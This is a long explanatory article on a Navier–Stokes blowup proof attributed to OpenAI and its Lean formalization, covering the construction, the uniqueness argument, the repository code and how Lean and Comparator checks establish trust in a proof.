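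These profiles leave out viscous friction in the direction of the axis, which is smaller than the main terms by a factor of q^(2h). Corrections of relative size q^(2h), q^(4h), q^(6h) and so on remove the error one order at a time. Because h is below 1/100, shrinking the error by a factor of q takes more than fifty corrections.

Infinitely many corrections might not add up to anything finite. OpenAI therefore multiplies each by a cutoff, a smooth function that is 1 near the singular point and 0 further away, and lets these regions shrink from one correction to the next. At any place away from the singular point, only finitely many corrections are nonzero. Close to it, so many are active that the error is smaller than any power of q. The resulting background flow u_B satisfies

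R(u_B, p_B) = −div T + E_B,

where div T is the force that the stress exerts and E_B is a flat remainder. This remainder can stay in the final force. The stress is about q^(−1 − h) and becomes infinite, so something has to cancel it.

### Pulses that carry momentum

OpenAI cancels the stress by adding waves w to the background. Apart from the pressure, the residual becomes

R(u_B + w) = R(u_B) + L(w) + div(w ⊗ w),

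where L(w) contains all the terms that are proportional to w, and w ⊗ w is the table of products of its components. A wave averages to zero, but its products need not. Suppose that fluid moving outwards circles slightly faster than its surroundings, and fluid moving inwards slightly slower. Both movements then carry angular momentum outwards. If the outward and circling parts of the wave are a cos φ and b cos φ, their product averages ab/2, because the average of cos² is 1/2. OpenAI chooses the waves so that these averages equal T to leading order. The last term in the formula then cancels the leading part of −div T.

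Since the stress is about q^(−1 − h), the waves need speeds of about q^(−1/2 − h/2). These speeds also become infinite, but more slowly than the vortex's speed.

Mathematicians already used oscillations in this way in convex integration, a method for constructing very irregular solutions of fluid equations. Lei and Ren point out that this proof differs in an important way, because the linear term L(w) would itself be an enormous force unless it nearly cancels. So w has to be a wave that the background flow would carry along by itself.

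Such a wave grows at first by taking energy from the background flow. In the annulus, the fluid circles the axis more slowly at larger radii. A parcel circling faster than the fluid around it moves outwards, where the surrounding fluid is slower still, so its excess speed increases and pushes it further out. This feedback makes the wave grow exponentially. But the difference in speed between neighbouring layers also tilts the wave and shortens its wavelength. Viscosity damps short waves more strongly, so the wave eventually decays.

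Let s measure the tilt. To leading order, the growth rate is

λ₀/√(1 + s²) − λ₀(1 + s²)/(1 + s₁²)^(3/2),

where λ₀ and s₁ are positive constants. The first term is the amplification and the second is the damping. During a pulse, s rises steadily from s₁/2 to 3s₁/2. The rate is positive at first, reaches zero at s = s₁ and then turns negative, so the height of the wave follows roughly a bell curve.

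This shape lets OpenAI start and stop a pulse with almost no force. Where q is about 2^(−ℓ), a pulse lasts for about ℓ² units of its natural time, and its size at either end is about e^(−cℓ²) for some constant c. Switching it on or off there causes an error of about the same size, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. A power q^N is about 2^(−Nℓ), whose exponent is only linear in ℓ, so for large ℓ the error is smaller than any fixed power of q, and the force that starts the pulses is therefore flat.

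The waves can carry momentum only in certain directions. A pulse transports angular and axial momentum in a ratio that depends on its orientation, and making it a times stronger multiplies both by a², which is never negative. OpenAI uses two families of pulses, with transport directions v₁ and v₂, so the stress must have the form

T = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ with c₁ and c₂ positive.

Stresses of this form fill a wedge, which OpenAI calls a cone. The background must keep its stress inside the wedge throughout the annulus and have enough shear (difference in speed between neighbouring layers) to make the waves grow. Lei and Ren note that, for a simplified column of fluid, the shear condition is the same as one Leibovich and Stewartson gave for a vortex to be unstable.

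Two adjustments to the background make this possible. The first is a small upward bias in the flow along the axis. In a vortex with perfect mirror symmetry, both sources of amplification would be too weak at the middle plane. The bias moves their weak spots to different heights, so one can make up for the other. The second is a fine ripple in the velocity across part of the annulus. A ripple with height 1/N and a wavelength of about 1/N has a slope that does not shrink as N grows. For large N, it therefore changes the shear substantially while barely changing the velocity or the five totals, and a small correction restores the totals exactly.

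### The auxiliary torus

The annulus needs many pulses, and their regions overlap. If two pulses were active at the same place and time, their product would add an unwanted stress. OpenAI prevents this with a two-dimensional torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. This torus only schedules the pulses and is unrelated to the three-dimensional torus of statement D.

Every pulse gets a small rectangle on this torus, and every radius r and time t corresponds to a point

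Y(r, t) = v_r r^d + v_t t,

with v_r = (1, 1 − √2), v_t = (√2 − 1, 1) and a fixed exponent d. Only the fractional parts of the two coordinates count. At a fixed radius, Y travels around the torus in a straight line as time passes, and a pulse is active only while Y is inside its rectangle. Pulses with overlapping regions get rectangles that do not overlap, so their products are exactly zero. A limited number of rectangle positions is enough, because each pulse overlaps with only a limited number of others.

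The pulses have to switch on and off faster on finer scales, so OpenAI speeds up the motion of Y by repeatedly applying the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 5). The matrix maps the torus to itself because its entries are whole numbers. Each application stretches the direction v_t by a factor of 4 + √2, about 5.4, but v_r by only 4 − √2, about 2.6. The pulses can then change quickly in time without changing equally quickly with radius. Such rapid changes with radius would cause large errors.

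The slope of v_t has to be irrational because of a further correction. The pulses supply the right stress on average over the torus, but at any one moment the actual stress is higher or lower. The difference produces a rapidly varying force F whose average is zero, and a small, rapid variation φ in the velocity can absorb it. To find φ, one solves

v_t · ∇φ = F

on the torus. The standard method writes F as a sum of waves e^(2πi k·Y), where k = (k₁, k₂) is a pair of whole numbers, and divides each wave by 2πi v_t·k. If the slope were rational, v_t·k would be zero for some k other than (0, 0), and the division would fail. The path of Y would then be a closed loop that misses most of the torus, so an average along the path could differ from the average over the whole torus.

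Even with an irrational slope, v_t·k could come so close to zero that the sum of the divided waves diverges. The choice of √2 prevents this. Here

v_t·k = (k₂ − k₁) + √2 k₁,

and multiplying this by (k₂ − k₁) − √2 k₁ gives (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁². This is a whole number, and it cannot be zero because √2 is irrational, so its size is at least 1. The factor (k₂ − k₁) − √2 k₁ is at most a constant times |k|, so v_t·k is at least a constant divided by |k|. The division can therefore enlarge each wave by no more than a multiple of |k|. That is harmless for a smooth F, whose waves shrink faster than any power of |k|. The bound that OpenAI derives from this is estimate (8.19), which takes a different form in the Lean proof.

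### Repeated correction

The first set of pulses removes the largest part of the residual, but the rest is smaller by a factor of only about q^(h/5) and still becomes infinite. OpenAI then repeats a cycle of four corrections:

- New waves cancel the parts of the residual that oscillate around the axis.
- Changes in the strength of the original pulses cancel the remaining average stress.
- The rapid velocity variation φ absorbs the differences from the average over the torus.
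- Small bumps in the velocity repair the integral conditions, so that the corrections can stay inside the annulus.

If a pulse's strength changes from a to a + b, its transport changes in proportion to 2ab + b². The term 2ab can be positive or negative, so combining changes in the two families can produce a stress in any direction, including directions outside the wedge. The next cycle handles the much smaller b² term.

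One cycle improves the bound on the residual by a factor of q^(h/10). Since h is below 1/100, it takes more than a thousand cycles to gain one factor of q. OpenAI proves by induction that every cycle gives this improvement. Taking a derivative of the residual weakens the bound by a fixed power of q, however many cycles have come before, so enough cycles make any given derivative as small as required. Shrinking cutoffs again combine the infinitely many corrections into one smooth flow, whose residual is flat.

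Lei and Ren simplify this stage. Their first pulses match the complete stress of the background, while OpenAI's first pulses match only its leading part. They also recompute the pressure once per cycle rather than after every correction.

According to Lei and Ren, Alpöge and Buckmaster's singularity for the forced Euler equations comes from successively finer oscillating layers, each amplified by the flow already constructed. In OpenAI's flow, by contrast, the collapsing vortex itself becomes singular, and the pulses supply the momentum transport it lacks.

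The flow still has to start from rest and stay within a bounded region. Multiplying the whole velocity by a cutoff would violate incompressibility, so OpenAI writes most of the velocity as the curl of another field and applies the cutoff to that field before taking the curl. The result is incompressible because a curl always has zero divergence. The rest of the velocity circles the axis, and it can be multiplied by the cutoff directly and stay incompressible because neither its speed nor the cutoff changes with the angle around the axis.

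The cutoffs add to the force only away from the singular point, where the flow has smooth limits as t approaches 1. The force and all its derivatives therefore have limits at t = 1, and OpenAI uses these limits to extend the force smoothly beyond t = 1 so that it reaches zero by t = 2.

A short calculation confirms that the energy of the whole flow stays bounded, including the pulses and the exterior. Multiplying the equation by u and integrating over space gives

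½ d/dt ∫|u|² + ∫|∇u|² = ∫ f · u.

The square root of ∫|u|² therefore grows at a rate of at most the square root of ∫|f|². The force is smooth and acts in a bounded region for a finite time, so it can supply only a finite amount of energy.

### Why every other solution fails too

To complete the proof of statement C, suppose that some other flow v with the same start and the same force is smooth for all time and has bounded energy. Let w = v − u be its difference from OpenAI's flow. Subtracting the two equations, multiplying by w and integrating over space gives

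½ d/dt ∫|w|² + ∫|∇w|² ≤ G(t) ∫|w|²,

where G(t) is the largest size of ∇u at time t. The integral of |w|² starts at zero and can grow only in proportion to itself, so it stays zero for as long as G is bounded. G is bounded up to any time before 1. The two velocities therefore agree at every moment before the singularity. But as t approaches 1, the speed of u grows without bound at points that approach the origin, whereas v is smooth there at t = 1 and so must stay bounded nearby. This is a contradiction, so v cannot exist.

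The uniqueness result, Lemma 10.5 in the written proof, concerns only the velocity. Adding the same number to the pressure everywhere at a given moment does not change the flow, so two solutions with equal velocities can have different pressures. The contradiction involves only the speed, so the pressures do not need to agree.

The inequality above assumes that nothing contributes from infinitely far away. This must be proved for v, because statement C requires v's pressure to be smooth but doesn't limit its growth with distance. OpenAI first uses the bounded energy of v to determine the gradient of the pressure difference. It then compares the two flows inside a large ball and shows that the effect of the ball's edge disappears as the radius grows. Estimate (10.19), which also differs in the Lean version, bounds the pressure's part of this effect.

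### The periodic case

For statement D, OpenAI shrinks the flow in the same way as Cao and colleagues and repeats it in every unit cube. For a large number λ, the new velocity is

λ u(λx, λ²(t − t₀)), with t₀ = 1 − 1/λ².

The fluid stays at rest until t₀, and the singularity still forms at time 1. A large enough λ leaves gaps between the copies, so they don't affect each other and together satisfy the equations with a smooth periodic force.

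Uniqueness is easier to prove for periodic flows. OpenAI integrates over a single cube, where the contributions from opposite faces cancel because the velocity and pressure repeat. The proof needs no estimate at large distances. It also needs no separate condition on the energy, since a smooth periodic flow has finite energy in each cube at any given time.

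## How was the proof turned into Lean code?

OpenAI has said very little about how GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean proof. OpenAI's announcement gives the 17 hours and the finishing date, but no counts of agents, messages or tokens like those for the earlier search. It doesn't describe the prompts or mention any human review of the code.

OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra, so more is known about it than about the internal model that found the argument. OpenAI's introductory page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

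OpenAI does not say whether a person or a model wrote the formal statement, or who compared it with Fefferman's. It also doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra worked from the 166-page paper or from an earlier write-up by the agents. If it used an earlier write-up, some differences between the paper and the code could come from later edits to the paper. It is also unclear whether the 17 hours include the Euler theorem. The company offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but the announcement includes none of them.

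The cost is unknown too. A reader of John D. Cook's post estimated it at one or two million dollars, without giving a source. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, calculated in a blog post on the day of the announcement that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. One or two million dollars would buy 20 to 40 billion tokens at that price, but OpenAI hasn't published a token count to compare this with.

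Another of Cook's readers wrote that the Lean work relied on Prove2Me, a tool that tracks which intermediate results have proofs. But the reader's evidence is a sentence from an Anthropic announcement, which doesn't establish how OpenAI worked.

### Draft, check, revise

AI systems generally write Lean proofs in a loop, which Bastounis and colleagues set out as a short program. The model starts with a theorem stated in Lean and a proof in mathematical English. It drafts a Lean proof, using the English one as a guide, and runs Lean on the draft. If Lean reports errors, the model revises the draft and reruns Lean until the file compiles. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that GPT-6 Astra worked this way, but it very likely did.

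A small piece of the uniqueness argument can serve as an example. To compare two flows inside a large ball, OpenAI uses a cutoff. The written proof starts with a smooth function φ that takes values between 0 and 1, equals 1 on the unit ball and is zero outside some larger ball. For R ≥ 1 it then sets

φ_R(x) = φ(x/R) and χ_R = φ_R⁸.

χ_R equals 1 on the ball of radius R and falls smoothly to zero further out. The eighth power in χ_R = φ_R⁸ is convenient because the gradient, 8φ_R⁷∇φ_R, has several spare factors of φ_R. The proof multiplies other functions by these factors to confine those functions to a bounded region.

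A mathematician sees at a glance that χ_R is smooth, but Lean needs a proof. The code below is an illustration, not OpenAI's own, in which the two functions have the names `ComparisonCutoffs.cutoff` and `ComparisonCutoffs.weight`:

```lean
import Mathlib
open scoped ContDiff
noncomputable section

abbrev Space := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)

def bump : ContDiffBump (0 : Space) :=
  ⟨1, 2, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩

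def cutoff (R : ℝ) (x : Space) : ℝ := bump (R⁻¹ • x)

def weight (R : ℝ) (x : Space) : ℝ := cutoff R x ^ 8
```

`ContDiffBump` is Mathlib's type for smooth functions that equal 1 on one ball and 0 outside a larger one. Here the radii are 1 and 2, and the two `norm_num` commands prove that 0 < 1 and 1 < 2.

A first draft of the smoothness proof might be `bump.contDiff.pow 8`, on the grounds that φ is smooth and so its eighth power is smooth. Lean rejects this draft with a type mismatch. The error message shows a proof that φ is smooth in a place that needs a proof that φ_R is smooth. The draft left out the rescaling, and the next version adds it by composing φ with the map that sends x to x/R:

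```lean
theorem weight_smooth (R : ℝ) : ContDiff ℝ ∞ (weight R) :=
  (bump.contDiff.comp (contDiff_const_smul R⁻¹)).pow 8
```

This theorem does not require the assumption R ≥ 1. It holds even for R = 0, because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, which makes χ_R equal to 1 everywhere.

The uniqueness argument also requires the slope of φ_R to be at most a constant divided by R, so that the effect of the ball's edge shrinks as the ball grows. This is obvious from the scaling on paper, but the Lean proof has to show that the derivative of φ is bounded and then apply the chain rule.

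For a long proof, people or models usually divide the work into lemmas. They can use `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing proofs and check that the main theorem follows from the lemmas before proving any of them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) documents a project in which AI agents worked on a result from quantum complexity theory for 110 days, from 7 March to 24 June 2026. Like software teams, the agents used lists of open tasks and pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. The project merged 1,790 pull requests and ended with 126,367 lines of Lean in 337 files. An outsider can use this kind of record to see the order in which the proof was built, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one for its 17 hours.

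### Inside the repository

Mathlib changes constantly, and code written for one version often fails with another, so every Lean project specifies the versions it needs. OpenAI's project uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, a release candidate, which is a test version released shortly before the final one. A program called elan installs the right version of Lean, and Lean's build tool, Lake, then runs the download and build commands on the front page.

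The front page gives no count of files or lines, but the line numbers that Bastounis and colleagues cite give some idea of the size. They place one theorem at lines 1,059 to 1,080 of `SmoothFamilyTorusInverse.lean` and another at line 576 of `R3/PressureFlux.lean`, and they reproduce an analysis by GPT-6 Astra that refers to line 354 of `SmoothFourierData.lean`. Together, these three files therefore have at least 2,000 lines, for steps that take up only a few pages of the written proof. For comparison, the average file in the MIP* = RE project has 375 lines.

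The table matches names in the code to parts of the written proof. Some names refer to files, and others refer to namespaces, which are prefixes that group related definitions.

| Name in the code | Contribution | Written proof |
|---|---|---|
| `SmoothFourierData` | Shows how fast the waves that make up a smooth function on the auxiliary torus shrink with frequency | Section 8 |
| `SmoothFamilyTorusInverse` | Solves v_t · ∇φ = F on that torus and bounds the solution | Section 8, Lemma 8.6 |
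| `ComparisonCutoffs` | Defines φ_R and χ_R | Section 10, Lemma 10.5 |
| `PressureRecovery` | Collects the assumptions about the two flows and their pressures | Section 10, Lemma 10.5 |
| `R3/PressureFlux` | Bounds the pressure's effect at the edge of the ball | Section 10, estimate (10.19) |
| `PeriodicUniqueness` | Handles uniqueness for periodic flows, judging by its name | Section 10, Corollary 10.6 |

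The parts overlap. For example, the theorem in `PressureFlux` is about the whole of space, but its proof uses the lemma `spatial_smooth` from `PeriodicUniqueness`. The lemma shows that a function smooth in time and space together is also smooth in space at any fixed time. The written proof doesn't need to mention this step.

Sections 8 and 10 of OpenAI's paper fill only about 23 of its 166 pages. The code also has to construct the flow, because the Lean theorem requires an actual force. The vortex and its corrections take up pages 24 to 62 of the paper, and the auxiliary torus and the pulses take up pages 62 to 87. The repeated correction cycles fill another 16 pages, and three appendices on the details of the background flow fill almost 40.

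### Velocities, derivatives and integrals

A velocity in OpenAI's code is a function of a pair (t, x), so `u (t, x)` is the velocity at time t and place x. The earlier sketch of statement C used a function of time that returns a function of space. Both versions contain the same information, but pairs make it easier to state that a flow is smooth in time and space together. Differentiating in space alone requires fixing the time first, with `fun x => u (t, x)`, the velocity at time t as a function of x.

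Much of this notation appears in the pressure term that `PressureFlux` bounds. On paper, with w for the difference between the two velocities and π for the difference between the two pressures, the term is

∫ π w · ∇χ_R dx.

In the Lean code quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, without the prefix of `weight`, it becomes

```lean
∫ x, (p - q) (t, x) * fderiv ℝ (weight R) x ((u - v) (t, x))
```

Here u and v are the two velocities, and p and q are the two pressures. Lean subtracts functions value by value, so `(p - q) (t, x)` is the pressure difference at time t and point x. Applying the derivative `fderiv ℝ (weight R) x` to the velocity difference w gives w · ∇χ_R, so the code doesn't need a gradient vector or a dot product.

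The code assumes that u and v are smooth in a separate list of assumptions, `PressureRecovery.Hypotheses`, rather than in the type `VelocityField`. The proof retrieves these assumptions as `H.smooth_u` and `H.smooth_v`. On the auxiliary torus, the code states smoothness as `ContDiff ℝ ∞ f`, the same expression as in the cutoff example.

The theorem in `PressureFlux` also assumes that certain integrals are finite. `MemLp g 3 volume` means that |g|³ has a finite integral over space and that g is measurable, a technical condition that makes the integral meaningful. OpenAI assumes this for the velocity u with exponent 3, and for the velocity difference with exponent 2, which amounts to finite energy. Each assumption also includes a numerical bound on the function's size at every time from 0 to T. The bound alone could hold even if the integral were infinite, because an infinite size would get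 the junk value 0. The `MemLp` condition rules this out.

The auxiliary torus needs different conventions. OpenAI represents a function on it as a function on the plane that repeats in both directions, so bounds only need to be checked on one unit square. OpenAI encodes a repeated derivative as a list of true and false values, whose length is the order of the derivative. `false` stands for a derivative in the first coordinate and `true` for one in the second, so `[false, true, true]` means one derivative in the first and two in the second. A separate Lean function swaps the two coordinates, so a lemma about derivatives in the first coordinate also covers the second.

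Constants need more care in Lean than on paper. Analysts often write C for any constant and let its value change from line to line, noting what it may depend on. In Lean, the order of the quantifiers determines what a constant can depend on. The theorem in `PressureFlux` has the form "there is a constant such that for every R ≥ 1 and every t between 0 and T …". The constant comes first, so it cannot depend on R or t.

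In `SmoothFamilyTorusInverse`, the Lean proof works out an explicit constant where the written proof has only C_m. For a derivative of order m it is

(6/2π) · (2π)^m · 3^(m+5) · Σ 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴,

where the sum runs over all pairs of whole numbers (k₁, k₂). (This takes the code's `omega` to be 2πi, the factor that appears when one differentiates a wave.) For m = 0 the constant is about 343, and each further derivative multiplies it by 6π, or almost 19. Its value makes no difference to the theorem, but the kernel needs a definite formula or a proof that some constant exists.

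A Lean project can also build more of the physics into its types. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, uda-lab's proof that weak solutions exist, takes the velocity at each time from a space that contains only divergence-free fields of finite energy, so nobody has to prove separately that the velocity has zero divergence. But this space treats two fields as equal if they differ only on a set of zero volume, so an element of it has no definite value at a single point. That suits weak solutions, but OpenAI's theorem is about ordinary derivatives and pressures at every point, so plain functions with separate conditions are the more natural choice.

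### What Mathlib supplied

Mathlib supplied general tools. It has derivatives, integrals, the spaces behind `MemLp`, smooth bump functions and Fourier transforms, which split a function into waves. It also has the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function in terms of its derivative. One consequence in three dimensions is

(∫ |g|⁶)^(1/6) ≤ C (∫ |∇g|²)^(1/2)

for every smooth function g that is zero outside a bounded region. OpenAI's code uses an inequality of this kind in `PressureFlux`.

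Even when Mathlib has the right general theorem, an author may need to derive the version a proof uses. Wang, who formalized weak solutions in two dimensions, needed Ladyzhenskaya's inequality, a standard tool for two-dimensional fluids. He derived it by applying the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality to the square of the speed. He also had to construct the spaces of divergence-free velocities and prove the properties of them that he needed.

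GPT-6 Astra probably had to write most of the fluid mechanics itself, because Mathlib has no theory of the Navier–Stokes equations and OpenAI's front page names no other library that its code needs. Wang lists several recent but separate Lean projects on partial differential equations, the broad class that includes Navier–Stokes. Armstrong and Kempe formalized a central theorem on the smoothness of solutions to elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as a settled temperature. They believe theirs is the first machine-checked proof of a major theorem in the modern theory. Bedrossian formalized Landau damping, the fading of waves in a plasma without friction.

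The pressure is a good example. In an incompressible fluid, the velocity determines the pressure up to a constant at each time (if the pressure behaves reasonably at large distances). The usual formula uses Riesz transforms, which multiply the wave with frequency ξ = (ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃) by iξ_j/|ξ|. This factor has size at most 1, so a Riesz transform cannot increase the integral of the square of a function. The corresponding bound for other powers is much harder to prove. The written proof uses it for the power 3/2 and cites a reference.

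A Lean proof cannot cite a book, so if a theorem isn't in Mathlib, someone must formalize it or find a way around it. In `PressureFlux`, the Lean proof takes a different route from the paper's and uses the easier bound for squares. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the code has separate lemmas for this bound, for exchanging a derivative with a Riesz transform, and for the effect of moving a cutoff past a Riesz transform. It also has an inequality for the unusual exponent 12/5, named `cutoff_interpolation_twelve_fifths`.

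### An unused pressure estimate

The repository contains another bound on the same pressure term, in `R3StressPressureEstimate.lean`. Bastounis and colleagues found a similar argument in that file, in the definition `regularized_flux_Bound`. The bound differs from estimate (10.19) in the paper, and the main Navier–Stokes theorem does not appear to use it, but Lean still checks it whenever someone builds the project.

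The unused lemma may be left over from an abandoned attempt, or from an agent that worked on the same step in parallel, but OpenAI has not explained it. It can't weaken the theorem, because a Lean theorem depends only on the results that its proof refers to, directly or through other lemmas. But it makes the code harder to read, since a reader who opens this file could easily mistake it for part of the argument. A line count would also overstate the length of the proof. Uda's project deals with this by keeping incomplete additional work in a separate part of the code, which the main theorems never import. It also publishes a map of its files and a graph of the dependencies between its results.

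### The Euler half

The other half of the repository formalizes OpenAI's theorem on the Euler equations. The written proof is about 56 pages long and constructs an infinite sequence of smooth flows rather than a collapsing vortex. Each flow is made by adding a small packet of waves to the one before. A packet is tiny at time 0, but the existing flow amplifies it until the velocity changes very steeply near the origin, and this steep change then amplifies the next, finer packet. The additions to the starting velocity shrink so fast that their sum is smooth. The times at which successive packets reach full strength approach a finite limit, while the steepness at the origin grows without bound. If the flow from the combined starting velocity stayed smooth past that limit, it would have to stay close to the flows in the sequence, so its steepness would also grow without bound, which contradicts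 smoothness.

The paper approximates a packet of frequency k by a series of k^(0.000001) terms, rounded down, so even a two-term series needs a frequency of at least 2^1,000,000, which has more than 300,000 digits. Lean can handle such frequencies because k can remain a symbol, as it does on paper. The paper also relies on the known theorem that every suitable smooth starting velocity has a smooth Euler solution for at least a short time. Mathlib doesn't have this theorem, so the repository must include a proof of whatever part the argument uses. Bastounis and colleagues expect that the Euler code, like the Navier–Stokes code, departs from its paper in places, but they have only examined it preliminarily and give no examples.

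## What does a successful Lean check establish, and what must still be trusted?

If Lean accepts OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes theorems, each formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by steps that a computer has checked one at a time. A reader who accepts this doesn't need to trust GPT-6 Astra or follow the 166 pages of the written proof, but still relies on several things:

- The formal statement means the same as Fefferman's text. No program can settle this, because Fefferman wrote in English.
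- Lean's axioms and logic do not contradict themselves.
- The kernel applies the logic correctly.
- The proof that reached the kernel is a proof of the statement that the reader has looked at.
- The machine works, including the compiler that produced the kernel, the operating system, the memory and the processor.

### From source file to kernel

Lean reads a source file one command at a time. For each theorem, a part of Lean called the elaborator fills in the details that the author left implicit, runs the tactics and assembles the proof object. Lean then passes the theorem's name, statement and proof object to the kernel. If the kernel accepts them, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything defined and proved so far, and saves the results in a compiled `.olean` file.

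When one Lean file imports another, Lean loads the imported file's `.olean` file without checking the proofs again. The first command on OpenAI's front page downloads Mathlib's `.olean` files, which another computer produced, so an ordinary build relies on that computer's check of Mathlib.

The kernel's check should catch any mistake the elaborator makes. But a project can also define its own tactics. These programs, called metaprograms, run during the build in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can tamper with the environment. In the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss collected earlier cases. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to prove `False`, a proposition that is never true and implies every other, and the trick did not show up in the output of `#print axioms`. In March 2025 users discussed `debug.skipKernelTC`,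 a setting that turns off the kernel's check.

Lean's leanchecker tool rechecks the contents of the finished `.olean` files in a fresh kernel, without running any of the project's tactics. This procedure is called replay.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny uses seven tiny files, all of which compile without errors, to show which check catches which trick. One file is honest, five appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5, and one states that 1 is prime. Replay rejects a file that skips the kernel, and inspecting the axioms exposes two others. The other three deceptive files use misleading definitions. They pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

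### The three axioms

In Lean, the standard axioms are short:

```lean
axiom propext {a b : Prop} : (a ↔ b) → a = b

axiom Quot.sound {A : Sort u} {rel : A → A → Prop} {x y : A}
  (h : rel x y) : Quot.mk rel x = Quot.mk rel y

axiom Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α
```

With `propext`, a proof can replace a proposition with an equivalent one wherever it occurs, for example x ≠ 0 with x² > 0 when x is a real number.

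In `Quot.sound`, `rel` is the relation that defines the groups, and `Quot.mk rel x` is the group that x belongs to. Mathlib constructs the real numbers by grouping sequences of fractions whose terms get closer and closer together. Two sequences represent the same number if their difference goes to zero. Almost any theorem about velocities therefore needs `Quot.sound`. Lean also uses this axiom to prove that two functions are equal if they agree at every input.

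Mathlib's `fderiv` uses `Classical.choice` to pick out a function's derivative, because a proof that the function is differentiable need not contain a formula for the derivative. Together, the three axioms also imply that every proposition is either true or false.

Mathematicians make these assumptions every day, usually without mentioning them. Lean's logic could still be inconsistent, in which case it would prove every statement, true or false. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro compared Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when infinitely many inaccessible cardinals are added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove that any exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match between the two systems, showing that any statement about whole numbers and sets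 of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in this extension of ZFC.

Statement C can be put in that form. A smooth function's values at points with rational coordinates determine the whole function, and a set of whole numbers can encode those values. A Lean proof of C therefore guarantees that C can also be proved from the extended axioms of set theory. The written proof uses ordinary analysis and does not appear to require inaccessible cardinals.

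### What `#print axioms` shows

For a finished version of the theorem `breakdown` in the earlier sketch of statement C, the command should give

```
'breakdown' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Any shortcut would add an entry:

| In the code | In the list |
|---|---|
| `sorry`, however far back | `sorryAx` |
| An axiom the author added | The name of that axiom |
| `native_decide` | An extra axiom, such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` |

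Lean warns about a `sorry` only where someone typed it. A theorem three files later that depends on the gap gets no warning, according to a description on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. Lean also inserts `sorryAx` itself when a step fails, as it did for a theorem about remainders in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean forum. A bug in Lean 4.9.0 sometimes suppressed the warning when the tactic `apply?`, which searches for a useful fact, found nothing. As a result, the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, included some false proofs. Wang Jingting noticed them in April 2025, and `#print axioms` would have exposed them.

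An added axiom can be legitimate. Rute can imagine a proof that assumes an important earlier result because formalizing it would be too hard, but he thinks every such axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust. In the Navier–Stokes proof, an obvious candidate was the bound for Riesz transforms that the paper takes from the literature. If GPT-6 Astra had assumed that bound, it would appear by name in the list of axioms.

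With `native_decide`, Lean proves a statement by compiling and running a program and accepting the output. This is useful for long calculations, but the reader must trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. In October 2023 Carneiro used it to prove `False` without the usual axiom appearing in the proof's list of axioms. In response, the developers added another axiom to mark any use of the compiler (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). OpenAI's argument consists mainly of estimates, so formalizing it should require little use of `native_decide`.

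### How Comparator works

The list of axioms doesn't show what the theorem's name or the definitions in its statement mean. In a hostile project, a metaprogram could also interfere with the command that prints the list. Comparator deals with both problems. It needs two files, which Reservoir's *Comparator* calls the challenge and the solution. The challenge states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and must come from someone the reader trusts. The solution contains the same theorem with a proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow.

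1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which lets a program read the disk but restricts where it can write.
2. A second program, lean4export, writes the result out as a list of definitions, theorems and proof objects.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way. If the solution contains a malicious metaprogram, it runs at this stage, inside the sandbox.
4. Comparator checks that the two exports contain the same statement and that every definition used in the statement is identical.
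5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel. If the user asks for it, nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checks the export too.

Step 4 prevents a submission from weakening the theorem by changing a definition. If a solution redefined `IsSolution` so that nothing could satisfy it, the text of the theorem would stay the same, but Comparator would detect that the two definitions differ.

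The guarantee holds only if the reader can trust the challenge and everything it imports, including the downloaded copy of Mathlib. The sandbox must also work, and at least one of the kernels used must be correct. The reader must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because a malicious build could have altered the challenge. Someone who wants the full guarantee should therefore run Comparator on a fresh copy of OpenAI's repository before running `lake build`.

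When Rute called for better standards in December 2025, he thought Comparator was in beta at best and did not know whether anyone used it. Nine months later, OpenAI included instructions for using it with its proof for the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem.

### What outsiders can do with OpenAI's challenge files

Those instructions are in the ComparatorChallenges part of the repository. With a challenge file, an outsider can read the theorem and its definitions closely and let the computer check the proof, including the vortex, the pulses and the auxiliary torus. In Comparator's normal setup, the person who doubts a proof controls the challenge file. But here OpenAI supplied both the proof and the challenge file, so someone outside the company has to read the file.

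A sceptic can also use a different challenge, such as the version of statement C in Formal Conjectures. Its definitions differ from OpenAI's, so Comparator would not accept OpenAI's theorem directly. Someone would first have to prove in Lean that OpenAI's version implies the Formal Conjectures version. This should be far easier than proving the original theorem, because both versions describe the same equations in slightly different ways. Lean would check this proof too, so the sceptic would no longer have to judge OpenAI's definitions.

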